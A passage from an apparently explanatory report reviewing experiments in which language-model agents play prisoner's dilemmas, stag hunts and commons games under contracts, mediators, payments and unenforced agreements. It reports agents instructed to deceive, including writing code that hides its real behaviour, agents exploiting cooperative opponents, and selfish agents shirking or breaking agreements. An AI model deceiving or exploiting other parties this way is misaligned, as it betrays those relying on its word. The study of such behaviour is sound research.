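Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other, using the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs as in this report. Each program could read its opponent's code and then played ten rounds. Afterwards each agent saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program. The agents did this ten times per match, and each pairing played ten matches.

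The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest to use deception where it helped, including code that did not do what it appeared to do.

All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited moderately. The deceptive agents didn't score much more than their opponents, despite their instructions. Another language model classified the tactics. In its classification, the deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely, while the cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and rarely tried to exploit anyone.

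Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if types with above-average payoffs became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the result depends on the starting mix. They did the same for the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player. In that game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix.

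These results provide less evidence about reading code than the set-up suggests. Programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match-up and much less afterwards, as the agents found that simple strategies like tit for tat worked well. Tit for tat needs only the record of earlier rounds. A one-shot dilemma has no such record, so the programs would have had to rely on the code.

The software ran the program each agent had submitted, so an agent couldn't depart from its program during the ten rounds. But it could write a different one for the next ten, even if the last one had been cooperative.

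In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads its partner's program and writes the best program it can in response. It then revises that program using error messages and the scores from trial games. The partner then does the same. In three games where both players always receive the same payoff, the agents quickly found the best outcome. They did less well at gathering food together on a grid, where performance varied a lot and fell in the later stages.

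These tasks test coordination. No agent could gain by deceiving or exploiting a partner, so the results don't show whether agents would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In a one-shot dilemma, the method would probably lead self-interested agents to defect. The finished programs don't read their opponents' code, so an agent writing a reply can't change the other program's choice and does better by defecting. Programs like FairBot avoid this problem because their choice depends on the opponent's code.

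### When the contract can't see everything

A contract can enforce only what somebody can observe. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, studied this limit by adding hidden effort to the prisoner's dilemma. Players choose whether to cooperate or defect and whether to work hard at it. The contract can depend only on the first choice.

Suppose a contract forces Tanya and Cinque to cooperate. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, the payoffs used here leave them with this game:

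| | Cinque works hard | Cinque shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya works hard** | 2.67, 2.67 | 2.17, 3 |
| **Tanya shirks** | 3, 2.17 | 2, 2 |

If Cinque works hard, Tanya gets 3 by shirking and 2.67 by working hard, so the best outcome, in which both work hard, is not an equilibrium. If Cinque shirks, Tanya does slightly better by working hard. With these payoffs, the remaining problem is a game of Chicken, in which each player hopes the other will do the work, although Huang and colleagues liken it to a prisoner's dilemma.

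In one equilibrium Tanya works and Cinque shirks, and in another they swap roles. Both give a total of 5.17, slightly below the best total of 5.33. But the players may not agree on who does the work. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each works hard a third of the time and gets 2.33 on average. This is still much better than the 0.67 each gets without a contract, when both defect.

In the experiment, each of five language models played thirty such scenarios against a copy of itself. The scenarios were stories about AI risks with different payoffs, which the players saw in full. Before choosing, the players negotiated for up to five turns. If they agreed, another model turned the agreement into a short program that could fine a player, transfer a payment or override a choice. The program then ran automatically.

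With an enforced contract, models told to maximise their own payoff cooperated about 82% of the time, but both players cooperated and worked hard in only 39% of games. Models told to maximise the players' total payoff did both in nearly every game. The gap between the two groups was 60 percentage points when effort was hidden but only 16 points in the ordinary dilemma, and the smaller gap could be due to chance.

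The 39% figure overstates the loss because it counts a game as a failure even if just one player shirked. In payoffs, the selfish models with contracts earned 63% of what the other models earned without contracts.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no contract can secure the best outcome among self-interested agents in such settings. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption that every available contract sometimes fails to make the best outcome an equilibrium. Their more important contribution is identifying cases where this assumption holds, such as when defecting leaves the same evidence as cooperating or when the temptation to defect is greater than any fine the contract can impose.

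Checking commitments before play might solve the problem in the first case. A contract based only on finished work can't detect whether Tanya shirked, but reading her policy beforehand could show whether she will.

Agents can also write bad rules, even when those rules are enforced. In a fishing game, five agents shared a lake for twelve months and could vote on rules. The stock doubled each month up to a maximum of 100 fish, so each agent could have taken ten fish a month without depleting it. Under enforced rules they caught no more in total than with no rules, and significantly less when the growth rate was fixed. They set their catch limits too low and rarely raised them, renegotiating in only 12% of the rounds in which the rule was demonstrably wasteful.

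### Contracts, mediators and repetition compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. Six models were told to maximise their own points and played every possible partner, including copies of themselves. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning.

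The mediator in this study resembles an assurance contract. Each model first designs a mediator, then votes for the proposals it approves of. Each player then decides separately whether to let the winning mediator choose its move. A good mediator cooperates only if both players delegate to it. The vote keeps the players from delegating to different mediators.

Tewolde and colleagues use "contracts" to mean payments that depend on the players' actions, like the offers in Varian's scheme. The models also propose and vote on these contracts, and the winning one takes effect only if everyone accepts it.

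In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so the average payoff minus 1 equals the cooperation rate. The last column shows the cooperation rate after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Arrangement | What backs it up | Cooperation among all six models | After successful models spread |
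|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | Nothing | 10% | 0% |
| Repetition with the same partner | The partner can retaliate | 77% | 98% |
| Changing partners who see one's record | Later partners can retaliate | 41% | – |
| The same, with past partners' records too | Later partners can retaliate | 36% | – |
| Mediator | The mediator makes the move | 83% | 100% |
| Payments | The software transfers the points | 84% | 100% |

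In the one-shot game, GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time. The other models nearly always defected, whether or not they used extended reasoning.

Payments and mediators did about equally well here. Each pairing played only three times, so the one-point difference between them isn't meaningful. Payments had failed among Zhu and colleagues' learning agents, but language models can propose a sensible payment at the start, whereas a learning agent has to find one by trial and error.

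Some models failed to use a mediator that would have helped them. GPT-4o sometimes identified handing its choice to the mediator as the better option but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable". Such mistakes are mostly absent from the last column because the models that made them had become rare.

Reputation worked badly, and giving players more information about past partners seemed to make it work slightly worse. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In Krellner and Han's simulations, where reputation worked well, all players used the same rule for judging others, whereas these models had to make up their own.

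Payments were the least effective arrangement in a stag hunt, where the players need only assurance. Out of a possible 5, average payoffs were 3.67 with no arrangement, 4.33 with payments and at least 4.7 with each of the other arrangements. Payments did little or nothing for GPT-4o and the small Qwen model, perhaps because the payments complicated a simple game.

The mediator and the payments are binding, so their success doesn't show that the players would keep a deal they could break. The same is true of the laboratory experiments with people. Repetition involves no binding deal, but it gives players a selfish reason to cooperate.

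### Do language models keep agreements that nobody enforces?

Huang and colleagues did test this. In some of their games, the models negotiated an agreement in plain language and knew that nothing would enforce it. The table shows how often both players cooperated and worked hard in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, averaged over the five models:

| Instruction to the models | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
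|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| No added instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the total payoff | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Without an added instruction, the models did as well with an unenforced agreement as with an enforced contract. They worked hard even though they weren't allowed to mention effort in the agreements. In Charness's experiment in Barcelona, by contrast, most people broke their promises to cooperate.

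Concern for the total payoff doesn't explain this for most of the models, which behaved selfishly until they had negotiated. Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to the total in the ordinary dilemma without a contract. On the payoffs used here, an agent that adds λ times the total to its own payoff prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if λ is above 2. The estimates of λ were close to zero for four models and at least 4 for GPT-4o.

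Playing against copies of themselves can't alone explain why the models cooperated either, since they also played copies when they had no contract and mostly defected. The agreement, or the conversation that led to it, made the difference. Perhaps the models had learned from human text that one should keep agreements. If so, the payoffs left out some value the models placed on keeping their word, and the models weren't in a true prisoner's dilemma.

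Among the models told to maximise their own payoff, only GPT-5.4 Mini reached the best outcome under unenforced agreements, in 52% of its games. The other four never did. Some pairs may have failed to agree, and others may have cooperated as promised but shirked, so this doesn't mean that those four always broke their word. In the fishing game, selfish agents tried to take too many fish in 39% of rounds under unenforced rules and in 28% under enforced ones, where the software cut their catch to the limit.

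Also, nobody checked before play whether the models would keep the unenforced agreements. Each model had only the other's promise to rely on, so even an updateless agent might have had no reason to cooperate. Language models can be copied, which makes a better test possible, but none of these studies ran it. Experimenters could run many copies of each player to see what it does once a contract activates, activate the contract only if the copies cooperate, and then let the players choose freely.
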